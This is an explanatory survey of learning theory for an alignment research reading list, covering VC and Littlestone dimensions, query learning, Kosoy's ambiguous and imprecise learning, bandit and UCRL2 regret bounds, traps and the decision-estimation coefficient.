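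- With enough examples, the observed error rates of all members of H are probably close to their true errors at the same time.
- H has finite VC dimension.

If H shatters 2m points, m examples leave the labels of at least m of those points undetermined. When every labelling is equally likely, the learner gets half of the unseen points wrong on average, and so at least a quarter of all 2m points. So no number of examples is enough to learn a class of infinite VC dimension. The class of all labelling rules on an infinite domain shatters every finite set, so a learner needs some restriction on its hypotheses.

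In the other direction, *Sauer's lemma* shows that a class of finite dimension d can label m points in only polynomially many ways. For 100 points, thresholds give 101 labellings and intervals 5,051, out of about 10³⁰. The proof can then apply the union bound to labellings instead of hypotheses. Up to constant factors, the agnostic sample complexity is

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

When the truth is in the class, ε replaces ε², apart from a possible factor of ln(1/ε) on d.

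These guarantees hold for every distribution, which makes them weak for large neural networks. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David suggest treating a class with k parameters as finite, because a computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits, such as 64. For a network with 25 million weights, the agnostic bound above then requires almost 900 billion examples. Image classifiers of that size learn from about a million, so something other than the size of the class must explain their success.

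### Learning when an adversary chooses the examples

An agent affects what it sees next, so it can't assume that a fixed distribution supplies its examples. *Online learning* makes no assumption about where the examples come from. In each round, the learner receives an instance, predicts its label and then sees the correct one. An adversary may choose the instances and labels as the rounds go on, as long as some hypothesis in H fits all of them. A *mistake bound* is a limit on the learner's total number of wrong predictions, however many rounds there are.

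It now matters which of the remaining hypotheses the learner uses. Suppose the bath system always uses the lowest threshold it hasn't ruled out. A user who finds 30.00°C fine, then 30.01°C, then 30.02°C, and so on, can cause 999 mistakes. If the system instead predicts by majority vote among the remaining thresholds, every mistake eliminates at least half of them, so the system makes at most 9 mistakes.

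The best possible mistake bound for any class is its *Littlestone dimension*. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) defines this dimension using a *mistake tree*, in which each branching point has an instance and two branches, labelled 0 and 1. The class shatters the tree if every path from the root to a leaf agrees with some hypothesis in the class. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree that the class shatters.

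No learner can guarantee fewer mistakes than this depth. Starting at the root, the adversary presents the instance at each node, declares the learner's prediction wrong and follows the branch for the correct label. The learner makes a mistake at every level, and some hypothesis still fits all the labels.

Nick Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm makes at most the same number of mistakes. For each label, it computes the Littlestone dimension of the remaining hypotheses consistent with that label, then predicts the label with the larger dimension. *Model Theory and Machine Learning* (2018) leaves it as an exercise to prove that every mistake lowers the dimension. Suppose the remaining class has dimension d. If both labels left a class of dimension d, we could join two trees of depth d under the current instance to get a tree of depth d + 1, which is impossible. The label with the smaller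 dimension therefore leaves a class of dimension at most d − 1, and when the algorithm errs, that label is the correct one.

An infinite class can have a small Littlestone dimension. For example, the class of rules that each label one real number 1 and all others 0 has dimension 1, as *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) points out. The learner predicts 0 until it sees a number labeled 1, and then knows the rule.

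Thresholds on the real line have VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension. Suppose the user's threshold can be any real number between 30 and 40 degrees. The adversary presents 35 and contradicts the learner's prediction, which leaves either the upper or the lower half of the range. It then presents the midpoint of that half and contradicts the learner again. After 50 rounds the learner has made 50 mistakes, and a range of thresholds about 10⁻¹⁴ degrees wide still fits every answer. The adversary can continue forever, so the number of mistakes has no upper bound.

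The adversary succeeds by always asking about the narrow range where the learner is still uncertain. A random temperature rarely falls there. If the learner uses any threshold that fits the past examples, it can make a mistake in round t only if that round's temperature is the closest so far to the true threshold on its own side. For a continuous distribution, this has probability at most 2/t. Summing over rounds, the expected number of mistakes is at most 14 in 1,000 rounds and 28 in a million.

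*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) notes that researchers usually take Littlestone's result as bad news, since classes as simple as thresholds fail. Every class of infinite Littlestone dimension contains arbitrarily long finite lists of thresholds, by a theorem of Saharon Shelah that *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (2018) translates from mathematical logic.

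Rounding the thresholds makes the mistake bound finite again, since a list of c thresholds has Littlestone dimension ⌊log₂ c⌋. Exact values for other classes are rare. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) derives a formula for intervals that gives 18 mistakes on 1,000 points. It also shows that the obvious strategy, waiting for a point inside the interval and then running a binary search for each end, is not always optimal. On seven points, this strategy can make 5 mistakes, while the best strategy makes at most 4.

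Dropping realizability also leads to many more mistakes here. *Model Theory and Machine Learning* gives a lower bound of √(dT/8) on the expected number of extra mistakes in T rounds, compared with the best hypothesis in a class of Littlestone dimension d. For the 1,000 rounded thresholds and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 106 extra mistakes, compared with a total of 9 mistakes when one threshold is exactly right.

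### Enough data but too little time

None of these bounds limits computation. If some program 10,000 bits long is correct, about 139,000 examples are enough by the finite-class bound, at the accuracy used above, to learn from the class of all programs of that length. But a learner that tests the programs one by one might have to test all 2^10,000 of them.

Some classes have faster algorithms. If some box in n dimensions fits all m examples perfectly, an algorithm can learn one by recording the smallest and largest value of each coordinate among the examples labelled 1, which takes time proportional to nm. If no box fits perfectly, for example because the labels are noisy, learning requires more data, and no algorithm always finds the box with the fewest errors in time polynomial in n and m unless P = NP.

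Learning may be easy even when searching for one kind of hypothesis is hard, because the learner might use a different kind. Cryptography gives stronger hardness results, which hold whatever kind of hypothesis the learner uses. Anyone with a public key can choose a bit, encrypt it and obtain a labelled example, with the encrypted message as the instance and the bit as its label. An efficient learner that could predict the labels of new messages would break the code. If the code is secure, no efficient learner exists for any class that contains its decryption rules.

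Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov applied this idea to intersections of halfspaces in 2006. A *halfspace* labels an input 1 if a weighted sum of its n coordinates passes a threshold, and an intersection of halfspaces labels it 1 only if every one of them does. Their proof assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the unique-shortest-vector problem, the problem of finding the shortest vector in a grid-like set of points when it is much shorter than the rest. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David state the result for inputs made of 1s and −1s. Under this assumption, for any fixed c > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can PAC learn intersections of nᶜ halfspaces, whatever form its hypothesis takes.

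The obstacle is computation rather than data. There are fewer than 2^(n²) halfspaces on such inputs, so about 1.4 million examples contain enough information to learn an intersection of 10 halfspaces on 100 coordinates. The hardness result also holds for any class that contains these intersections, including neural networks of moderate size. Although it covers only the worst case, it means that a theory of efficient learning has to assume something about the world beyond a small hypothesis class.

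### What queries make possible

Finite automata show that how a learner gets its data can matter more than the amount. With two input symbols, there are at most about 2²¹⁸ automata with 22 states, so a learner that predicts by majority vote among them would make at most 218 mistakes. But there are too many automata to compute the vote, and under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient algorithm learns automata from random examples alone.

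Chapter 8 of Kearns and Vazirani shows that a learner can efficiently learn a finite automaton if it can test strings of its choice and receive counterexamples to its wrong guesses. The learner collects strings that lead to different states and suffixes that tell those states apart.

Suppose the unknown automaton accepts a string of 0s and 1s if the number of 1s is divisible by three.

1. The learner tries the empty string, which the automaton accepts, and "1", which it rejects. They must lead to different states.
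2. It tries "0", "10" and "11". The first gives the same answer as the empty string and the other two give the same answer as "1", so the learner guesses an automaton with two states that accepts only strings without a 1.
3. It receives the counterexample "111", which the true automaton accepts.
4. Adding "1" to the end of "11" gives an accepted string, but adding it to "1" gives a rejected one. So "11" and "1" lead to different states, although they looked the same before.
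5. With three states and a few more trials, the learner has the correct automaton.

Each counterexample reveals at least one new state, so an automaton with n states needs fewer than n of them.

The learner needs the counterexamples. An automaton that accepts only one 20-bit string has 22 states, but finding that string by trial runs alone could take about a million attempts. Random examples can replace the counterexamples if an approximately correct answer is good enough. A guess with error above 0.05 would have a probability below 0.01 of fitting 93 fresh examples.

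Choosing its inputs mostly saves the learner computing time. Daga and Ramu cite a theorem by Peter Auer and Philip Long that queries on chosen inputs reduce the optimal number of mistakes by a factor of at most about 2.41 when each query counts towards the total. Kearns and Vazirani also cover a learner that cannot restart the automaton between trials, which is closer to the situation of an agent in the world.

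### Ambiguous online learning

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) extends the online model to hypotheses that allow more than one label for an instance. Each hypothesis h gives a set h(x) of possible labels for each instance x, like a credal set without the probabilities. One of the paper's examples is predicting a car's motion. Physics and the car's design limit where it can be a moment from now, and a hypothesis can express those limits without assuming anything about how the driver chooses among the possibilities.

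The learner predicts a set of labels α and then sees a single label y. If h* is the true hypothesis, the prediction is correct when

y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x)

If y is outside α, the learner has made an *overconfidence* mistake. If α contains a label that h* rules out, it has made an *underconfidence* mistake. Underconfidence mistakes are harder to learn from because the learner sees only y and may never find out that it was wrong.

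Kosoy proves that when the set of labels is finite and the truth is in the hypothesis class, the best mistake bound over N rounds is either constant, √N up to logarithmic factors, or N, depending on the class. In the classical theory, the bound is always either constant or N.

One of her examples produces √N. Each hypothesis hₖ says that instance k always has the label 1, while every other instance may have either 0 or 1:

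hₖ(k) = {1}, and hₖ(x) = {0, 1} for x ≠ k

Over 10,000 rounds, a strategy simpler than Kosoy's general algorithm makes fewer than 200 mistakes. For each instance, it predicts {0, 1} until the label 1 has come up 100 times without a 0, and then predicts {1}. If a 0 ever comes up, it predicts {0, 1} for that instance from then on. The learner makes at most 100 underconfidence mistakes, all on the true k. It can make an overconfidence mistake only after 100 rounds on the same instance, and at most once per instance, so it makes at most 99 of those. Kosoy's lower bound for this kind of class is √N, or 100 mistakes. A learner that saw the whole set h*(x) after each round would make only one mistake.

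Kosoy characterizes the three cases with two dimensions. When the *ambiguous Littlestone dimension* is finite, it equals the optimal number of mistakes. When it is infinite, the ordinary Littlestone dimension, with each set h(x) treated as a single label, determines which of the other two cases applies. A finite value gives roughly √N mistakes and an infinite value gives N. The ambiguous dimension can be much larger than the ordinary one. A class of 1,000 hypotheses like the hₖ can force 999 mistakes over a million rounds, whereas no classical class of that size can force more than 9.

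The proofs adapt ideas from chapter 21 of *Understanding Machine Learning*:

- **Shattered trees.** Kosoy's trees can have more than two branches at a point, and their paths can have different lengths. Only some of the steps on a path count as mistakes.
- **The Standard Optimal Algorithm.** Her version also tracks how many mistakes the learner has made according to each remaining hypothesis. Classical learners don't need this, because they can see all their mistakes.
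- **Weighted majority.** The textbook algorithm lowers the weight of a hypothesis that predicts badly. Kosoy discards hypotheses that the labels contradict, and raises the weight of a remaining one whenever the learner's prediction would be underconfident if that hypothesis were true.
- **Reduction to a finite class.** For an infinite class of ordinary dimension d, she runs the Standard Optimal Algorithm on its own predictions and overrides it in at most d rounds. Each choice of overrides gives one hypothesis, and at least one of them matches the truth for all N rounds.

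She also shows that the theory includes *apple tasting*, an older problem in which the learner finds out the correct label only when it predicts 1, as one learns whether an apple is bad only by biting it. Any apple-tasting problem has the same optimal mistake bound as a corresponding ambiguous problem.

The results still assume realizability, though a hypothesis that leaves the driver's behaviour open is more likely to be true than one that predicts it. Kosoy reports that classical methods don't seem to work without this assumption. She also leaves open the case where each hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions over labels, which would bring the theory closer to infra-Bayesianism. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) studies a similar problem, defining mistake bounds for three kinds of feedback and also covering the agnostic case.

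### What to study

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's book covers most of this material, and its preface mentions a solution manual, which helps a reader working alone. Sutherland's (2025) *Statistical Learning Theory*, a graduate course at the University of British Columbia, has free notes and assignments, and its schedule refers to the book's chapters.

| Topic | Chapter | Lectures in Sutherland's course, 2025 |
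|---|---|---|
| Finite classes | Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2–4 | 8 September |
| No free lunch and the fundamental theorem | Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 5–6 | 1 and 6 October |
| VC dimension | Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 6 | 29 September and 1 October |
| Computing time | Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 8 | Not scheduled |
| Online learning | Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 21 | 22 October and 3 December |
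| Automata and queries | Kearns and Vazirani, 8 | Not scheduled |

Sutherland expects students to be comfortable with proofs, probability, linear algebra and multivariate calculus, but not to know measure theory or functional analysis. She calls Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's book the easiest of her recommended texts to understand, but warns that it sometimes simplifies to the point of being incorrect. Important theorems are worth checking against her notes or against *Foundations of Machine Learning* by Mohri, Rostamizadeh and Talwalkar, which is closer to the level of detail in her lectures.

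A reader short of time can skip most of the course's second half, on optimization, margins and kernels, because the agenda's papers rarely use it. That time is better spent on the online learning chapter. A good test before starting *Ambiguous Online Learning* is to prove, without consulting the book, that the Standard Optimal Algorithm makes at most as many mistakes as the Littlestone dimension.

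## Regret bounds for bandits and reinforcement learning

A learner that predicts labels sees the correct label after every round, whatever it predicted. An agent that acts sees only the results of the actions it takes. If it flips one of two coins, it learns nothing about the other, so it must sometimes give up reward to gather information. A regret bound is an upper limit on how much reward it loses.

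The simplest case is the *multi-armed bandit*, a choice among A options called arms. Each arm a gives rewards between 0 and 1 with a fixed but unknown mean mₐ. In each of T rounds, the agent pulls one arm and sees only that arm's reward. The highest mean is m*, and the *gap* of arm a is Δₐ = m* − mₐ. Each pull of arm a adds Δₐ to the regret on average, so the regret is the sum over arms of Δₐ times the number of pulls of a. In the two-coin environment μ₁, where the right coin gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and the left with probability 0.5, the left coin has a gap of 0.1.

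### The upper confidence bound algorithm

An agent could try each coin a set number of times and then keep to the better one. But it would have to choose the length of the trial before knowing the gap. The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm avoids the choice by comparing the arms throughout the game:

1. Pull each arm once.
2. For each arm, compute the average reward so far and a width c(n) = √(L/2n), where n is the number of times the agent has pulled that arm and L = ln(2AT/δ).
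3. Pull the arm with the highest upper limit, which is its average plus its width.
4. Update that arm's average and width, and return to step 3.

*Optimism in the face of uncertainty* is the rule of pulling the arm with the highest upper confidence limit on its mean reward. An arm's limit can be high because its mean reward is high or because the agent has rarely tried it. Pulling the arm earns reward in the first case and provides information in the second.

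The regret bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality in three steps.

1. The average of n pulls misses the arm's mean by more than c(n) with probability at most 2e^(−L) = δ/(AT). There are A arms and at most T values of n, so by the union bound all the averages stay within their widths throughout the game with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. Suppose they do, and the algorithm pulls a worse arm a that it has already pulled n times. The upper limit of arm a is at most mₐ + 2c(n), and the upper limit of the best arm is at least m*. Since the algorithm chose a, we have Δₐ ≤ 2c(n) = √(2L/n).
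3. Therefore n ≤ 2L/Δₐ². The algorithm pulls arm a at most 2L/Δₐ² + 1 times, which costs at most 2L/Δₐ + Δₐ.

Setting δ = 1/T makes L grow like ln T, and the small chance of failure adds at most 1 to the expected regret. For the two coins and 100,000 flips, L is about 24.4, so the algorithm flips the left coin at most about 4,880 times and loses at most about 488. For 100 flips, the formula's limit is more than 2,000 left flips, so it gives no information about a game that short.

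The bound also becomes useless when the gap is tiny, although a tiny gap does little harm. Step 2 gives a bound that doesn't depend on the gaps. A pull of an arm that the agent has already pulled n times costs at most √(2L/n). Adding these costs for an arm with N pulls gives at most 2√(2LN), plus 1 for the first pull. The total over all arms is largest when each gets T/A pulls, so

regret ≤ A + √(8LAT)

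For the two coins, this bound is about 6,250, or 13 times the bound that uses the gap, but it holds for any two coins. The usual shorthand is Õ(√(AT)), where Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors.

No algorithm can have worst-case regret much below √(AT). Suppose two coins have biases 0.50 and 0.51, and the agent flips each 5,000 times. The difference between the observed rates has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the worse coin looks better about 16 percent of the time. With A arms, a gap of about √(A/T) is too small to detect reliably for most of the T rounds, and failing to detect it adds regret equal to a fixed fraction of √(AT). Lattimore and Szepesvári prove the upper and lower bounds in parts II and IV of *Bandit Algorithms*.

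### UCRL2

In a Markov decision process the agent's actions also affect which rewards are available later. Taking action a in state s gives an average reward r(s, a) and leads to state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). A bandit is the special case with a single state. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, extend optimism to S states with an algorithm called UCRL2. They measure regret against ρ*, the highest long-run average reward that any policy can achieve:

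regret = Tρ* − total reward over T steps

An agent that explores may end up far from where the reward is, and the *diameter* D measures how far. For each pair of different states, take the policy that gets from the first to the second in the fewest expected steps. The diameter is the largest of these expected times:

D = max over s ≠ s′ of min over π of E[steps from s to s′ under π]

In a ring of 20 rooms where the agent can step reliably in either direction, the diameter is 10. If half of all attempted steps fail, it is 20.

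UCRL2 works in episodes. It begins each one, at time t, by making a plan:

1. **Estimates.** It computes the average reward r̂(s, a) and the observed transition frequencies p̂(s′ | s, a) from the N times it has tried action a in state s.
2. **Confidence sets.** It keeps every Markov decision process whose rewards r̃ and transition probabilities p̃ satisfy, for all s and a,

 |r̃(s, a) − r̂(s, a)| ≤ √(7 ln(2SAt/δ) / 2N)

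 Σ |p̃(s′ | s, a) − p̂(s′ | s, a)| ≤ √(14S ln(2At/δ) / N), summing over s′

(N counts as 1 if the agent has never tried the action.)
3. **Optimistic planning.** It picks one of these processes and a policy that together give a long-run average reward within 1/√t of the highest that any such pair can give.
4. **Execution.** It follows this policy until it has tried some action in some state as often during this episode as in all earlier ones combined, then starts a new episode.

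Ordinary value iteration can carry out step 3, even though there are infinitely many plausible processes, if the choice of transition probabilities is treated as part of the action. Value iteration repeatedly computes the most reward available from each state when one more step is allowed. For each action, the best plausible probabilities come from moving as much probability as the set allows from the least valuable states to the most valuable one. For example, if three states have values 10, 6 and 1, their estimated probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the probabilities may differ from these estimates by a total of 0.2, then the optimistic probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This raises the expected value from 7.0 to 7.9.

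A change of plan can reduce the agent's total reward by about D, because the agent may be in the wrong place for the new plan. The stopping rule in step 4 keeps such changes rare. With 20 states and 5 actions, UCRL2 makes at most about 1,630 plans in its first million steps.

With probability at least 1 − δ, for every starting state and every T > 1, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

34 · DS · √(AT ln(T/δ))

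The proof resembles the one for UCB. If the true process is in the confidence set, the optimistic plan's predicted average reward is at least ρ*, up to a small planning error. The regret is therefore at most the amount by which the plan's predicted reward exceeds the reward it earns. Errors in the estimated rewards contribute about √(SAT), as if each of the SA state-action pairs were an arm.

Errors in the transition probabilities add more regret. The amount depends on how much the values of two states can differ. This difference is at most D, because an agent in the less valuable state s′ can reach the more valuable state s″ in at most D steps on average, miss at most D in expected reward on the way, and then do as well as if it had started in s″. The transition widths also contain an extra factor of √S, so the total regret from these errors is about D · √S · √(SAT) = DS√(AT).

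For a lower bound, Jaksch and colleagues take any S and A of at least 10, any D ≥ 20 log_A S and any T ≥ DSA. For every algorithm, there is a process of this size on which the expected regret is at least

0.015 · √(DSAT)

Apart from constants and logarithms, the two bounds differ by a factor of √(DS).

### How many steps the bound needs

A corollary gives the number of steps after which the average regret per step is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ:

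T ≥ 4 · 34² · (D²S²A/ε²) · ln(34DSA/(δε))

Take 20 states, 5 actions, diameter 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Then D²S²A/ε² is 20 million and the logarithm is 15.73, so

T ≥ 4 × 1,156 × 20,000,000 × 15.73 ≈ 1.45 × 10¹²

That is 1.45 trillion steps in a world with 100 state-action pairs. This would take about 46,000 years at one step per second, or about 17 days at a million simulated steps per second.

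Part of this comes from rounding in the proof. Solving the theorem's inequality numerically gives about 7 × 10¹¹ steps, and the longer inequality that yields the constant 34 gives about 2 × 10¹¹. Even so, the bound is far too weak to describe how an agent would do in a ring of 20 rooms. For the first 5.9 billion steps, it is higher than the regret of an agent that earns nothing.

The lower bound does not show that learning must take this long. It doesn't apply to processes with 5 actions, but for 20 states, 10 actions and diameter 30, it implies that reaching an average regret of 0.01 takes at least 13,500 steps on some process. The corollary guarantees that regret only after about 3 × 10¹⁵ steps. The number of steps needed for the hardest process lies somewhere between these figures, and most processes are presumably easier.

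The bound does show how the difficulty may grow. Ignoring the logarithm, doubling the number of states or the diameter quadruples the required number of steps. Ten objects with ten states each have ten billion joint states. Going from 20 states to that many multiplies the bound by 2.5 × 10¹⁷, even if the diameter stays the same. This is a strong reason for Kosoy's interest in environments that an agent can describe and learn in parts.

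### Traps

The bound also requires a finite diameter, which the real world does not have. Suppose a machine is either Working or Broken and has two buttons. While it works, the safe button gives a reward of 0.8 per press and changes nothing, and one press of the other button breaks it. A broken machine gives a reward of 0 forever. No policy can return it to Working, so the expected time from Broken to Working is infinite. The diameter D is therefore infinite, and so is UCRL2's bound.

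A better algorithm can't fix this if the agent doesn't know which button is safe. Suppose it presses the left button first with probability p. Its expected regret over T steps is at least about 0.8pT if the left button is fatal, and at least about 0.8(1 − p)T if the right one is. For any p, one of these bounds is at least 0.4T, so the class containing both environments isn't learnable.

Optimism makes traps more dangerous. Suppose UCRL2, with δ = 0.05, happens to start with the safe button. Within about 2,000 presses, the data show that this button pays less than 1. The confidence set still allows the untried button to pay 1 and do no harm, so the algorithm presses it.

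A prior doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose there is a third action that leaves the machine alone and pays 0.3, and each button is equally likely to be the one that breaks it. Guessing a button is worth about 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 per step on average, so over a long game a Bayes-optimal agent guesses and breaks the machine half the time.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives death as the most notable trap in the real world. The problem is hard to avoid in alignment because an AI system that learns what people value by trying things might do something irreversible before it learns that they object. The system needs a source of safety besides its own experiments, such as the advisor in Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning.

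### Weaker assumptions about the state

UCRL2 assumes that every state is reachable in reasonable time and that the agent always observes its current state. Several later entries on the *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* relax one of these assumptions.

The *bias* of a state is roughly how much more total reward the best policy collects on average when it starts there than when it starts from its typical long-run position. The *bias span* is the difference between the highest and lowest bias. It is never more than the diameter and can be much less. For example, if every room of a building has one switch that gives a reward of 1 and another that gives 0, the best policy gets 1 per step wherever it starts, so the bias span is 0 even if the farthest room takes 10,000 steps to reach.

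Jaksch and colleagues explain that the REGAL algorithm replaces the diameter with a bound on the bias span, but the learner must know such a bound in advance, or the dependence on S gets worse. Fruit and colleagues' 2018 paper also uses a known bound, and its planning is computationally efficient. Using the bias span does not solve the problem of traps, because an agent that starts in Broken loses another 0.8 with every step, which makes the bias span infinite as well.

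In a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent sees an observation that depends on a hidden state. Two rooms may look identical but need different actions, so the agent has to remember how it reached the room it is in. Learning is harder because the agent may not know when it has returned to the same situation. If it could restart at will, it could compare plans from the same starting point. In the list's 2005 paper, Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour do without restarts by having the agent follow a strategy that approximates a reset.

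A POMDP with finitely many hidden states is *communicating* if an agent in any state can eventually reach every other state with probability 1. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* states that every class of such POMDPs is learnable. Learnability alone does not give a useful rate.

Ortner and colleagues' 2019 paper covers a learner with several candidate ways to summarize its history as a state. One candidate might keep only the last observation and another the last three. At least one candidate must turn the environment into a true Markov decision process, and the learner must identify such a candidate while earning reward. Like the other papers, this one still assumes that the learner has an exact description available.

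### The decision-estimation coefficient

The results so far rely on optimism, but optimistic algorithms sometimes miss the best way to learn. Suppose the two-coin agent gets a third action that gives no reward but reveals which coin is better. If UCB knows the action's reward is 0, it never takes the action, because the action's upper limit is also 0, below that of either coin. An agent with 100,000 flips ahead would do better to take the action once, incurring a regret of 0.6, and then always flip the better coin, which adds no further regret.

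The *decision-estimation coefficient* (DEC) measures how well an agent can balance reward and information in any class of models. Foster, Kakade, Qian and Rakhlin introduced it in 2021, and Foster, Golowich and Han's 2023 paper, which is on Kosoy's list, gives tighter bounds. A model M gives a distribution over observations, M(a), for each action a. Write f_M(a) for the expected reward of a under M, and V(M) for the highest such reward. The distance between two distributions is the *Hellinger distance*, whose square is

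D²(P, Q) = ½ Σ (√P(o) − √Q(o))², summing over observations o

Let M̄ be the agent's current estimate of the environment and p a distribution over actions. The constrained version of the DEC is

dec_ε(H, M̄) = min over p of max over M of (V(M) − E_p[f_M(a)])

where the maximum covers only the models in H that satisfy E_p[D²(M̄(a), M(a))] ≤ ε². These are the models that would produce nearly the same observations as the estimate when the agent acts according to p. The agent can't easily tell them apart, so it needs low regret in all of them. It doesn't need low regret in the others, because the data will soon rule them out.

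For the two coins, suppose the estimate gives each a bias of 0.55, and the agent flips each with probability one half. The average squared distance to either μ₁ or μ₂ is about 0.00127. If ε = 0.04, then ε² = 0.0016, so both models qualify. Every p has regret of at least 0.05 in one of them, and the DEC is 0.05. If ε = 0.03, neither model qualifies and the DEC is 0.

In the corresponding algorithm, an estimator supplies a new M̄ in every round and the agent samples its action from the minimizing p. The regret is roughly T times the DEC, where ε² is the average estimation error per round. For ordinary bandits, the DEC is proportional to ε and ε is about 1/√T, which recovers the √T rate.

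The same definition covers bandits with infinitely many arms and structured rewards, as well as episodic reinforcement learning, where an "action" is a whole policy for one episode and an "observation" is everything that happens in that episode. The DEC therefore unifies many separate proofs, and in the classical setting the upper and lower bounds it gives nearly match. The agent still needs a good estimator, and computing the minimizing p may be infeasible.

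### Low regret in the class and failure outside it

All the classical bounds assume realizability, and low regret in a large class need not carry over to an environment outside it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the example of an agent that has a good action and a bad one, and whose hypothesis class contains only bandits. The agent plays the bad action as long as its observations follow the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1, …, and switches to the good action forever once the pattern breaks.

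In a bandit where each observation is 0 or 1 with fixed probabilities, the alternating pattern soon breaks. The agent plays the bad action at most about 2.2 times on average, so its regret is tiny. In an environment whose observations always alternate, it plays the bad action forever. Adding all finite-state communicating POMDPs to the class fixes this example but allows another, in which the trigger is a 1 at every square-free time step.

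The regret bound doesn't rule out such an agent. Reasonable training processes may well never produce one, but a proof of safety would need some other property that rules it out.

The usual alternative is an agnostic guarantee, which compares an agent with the best policy in a given class. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, point out that such guarantees are hard to get once a learner acts. With finitely many policies, the regret grows with the square root of their number, and for infinite classes there are impossibility results. In reinforcement learning, these guarantees usually require an infeasible amount of data.

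Realizability can also fail when agents learn about each other. Suppose Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a class H. A strategy that does well against everything in H may not be in H, and if Alice uses one that isn't, Bob's assumption about her is false. Finding a natural class that contains strategies that do well against all its members is the *grain of truth problem*, which is still open in general despite some recent progress.

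### Imprecise bandits

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025) studies bandits in which each hypothesis assigns every arm a credal set of outcome distributions. In each round, the agent picks an arm, and an adversary picks any distribution from the true hypothesis's set for that arm. The adversary's choice can change between rounds and can depend on what the agent has done. The agent knows the class of hypotheses but must learn which one is true.

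One of her examples is a city with a road to the beach, a road to the cinema, and a third road that crosses both. Every day the learner sets the traffic lights and then counts the trips. The expected number of trips on the crossing road and the expected total number of leisure trips are both unknown constants. Residents divide their leisure trips between beach and cinema unpredictably, and the split may depend on the lights.

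Suppose each light has a 60-second cycle, and the two unknown constants, in normalized units, are 0.2 for the crossing road and 0.8 for leisure. The setting with the best worst case stops leisure drivers for 20 seconds per cycle on both roads. Kosoy's formula then gives a total expected wait of 8, however residents divide their trips. If everyone went to the beach and the planner knew it, other settings could reduce the wait to nearly 4.8. Her definition of regret compares the learner with the guaranteed 8, not with 4.8.

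Neither stochastic nor adversarial bandit theory covers this case. The division of trips can change every day, which the stochastic theory does not allow. The adversarial theory allows arbitrary changes, but it needs either a limited number of arms or rewards that vary in a regular way from one arm to the next. The lights have infinitely many settings, and drivers may change their habits abruptly when a light's duration passes some threshold. Kosoy nevertheless proves a regret bound of Õ(√N) over N days.

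The bound requires each hypothesis to constrain the expected outcome by linear equations, such as "leisure trips total 0.8 on average", and does not allow inequalities. The learner must see both the outcome and the reward. She notes that simple examples often have poor regret bounds when the learner sees only the reward and each hypothesis sets a minimum reward.

### A robust version of the DEC

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, remove the linear structure from the general theory. A model M now gives a credal set M(a) for each action. An environment is consistent with M if, after every history, it draws its observation from some member of M(a). Write f_M(a) for the lowest expected reward of a under M(a), and V(M) for the highest of these values over all actions. The regret of policy π against M is

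Reg(π, M, T) = max over environments consistent with M of (T · V(M) − expected total reward)

Several models can be true of the same environment. An agent with low regret against all of them earns, on average, at least about as much as the strongest one guarantees.

The best single policy in hindsight would be a stronger benchmark, but Appel and Kosoy cite a family of robust decision processes in which every learner's regret against it grows exponentially with episode length.

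They change the DEC in three ways:

- **Distance.** A model counts as close to the estimate if the estimate's distributions nearly all lie inside the model's credal set. An estimated bias of 0.5 is at distance 0 from "between 0.3 and 0.6", although the reverse is not true.
- **Reward.** The regret term compares V(M) with the reward that the estimate predicts for the agent's action. M's own worst case may be much lower than what the environment actually pays.
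- **Cutoff.** A model just outside the distance limit still counts, with less weight. At twice the allowed squared distance, for example, it counts half.

They call the result the *fuzzy DEC*. For weights w on models that sum to at most 1, it is

dec_ε(H, M̄) = min over p of max over w of E_{w,p}[V(M) − f_M̄(a)]

subject to E_{w,p}[D²(M̄(a) → M(a))] ≤ ε²

The arrow marks the one-sided distance. Their main theorem bounds the regret of the resulting algorithm for every M in H:

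Reg ≤ 2T · dec_ε(H) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T)

Here dec_ε(H) is the largest fuzzy DEC over all possible estimates, and β bounds the estimator's total squared error, except with probability δ. The new term α bounds how much the estimator overestimates rewards in total, which is necessary because an estimate can be consistent with a true model and still be too high. Suppose an arm's reward is at least 0.7 under the model, its actual reward is always 0.8, and the estimator keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the model, but over 1,000 rounds it overestimates the total reward by 100.

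For finitely many models and observations, their estimator works like a prediction market. Each model is a bettor with some initial wealth, and the market's odds are the estimate. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A true model makes money on average when the odds are far from its credal set. Its wealth can't exceed the bettors' total, so the estimator's total error is bounded. Another bettor, the pessimist, profits when the odds overestimate the reward, which bounds α in the same way.

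The resulting limits are β ≤ ln(2|H|/δ) and α ≤ √T · (2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ))). For 1,000 models, a million rounds and δ = 0.001, β is at most about 14.5 and α at most about 5,400, or 0.0054 per round.

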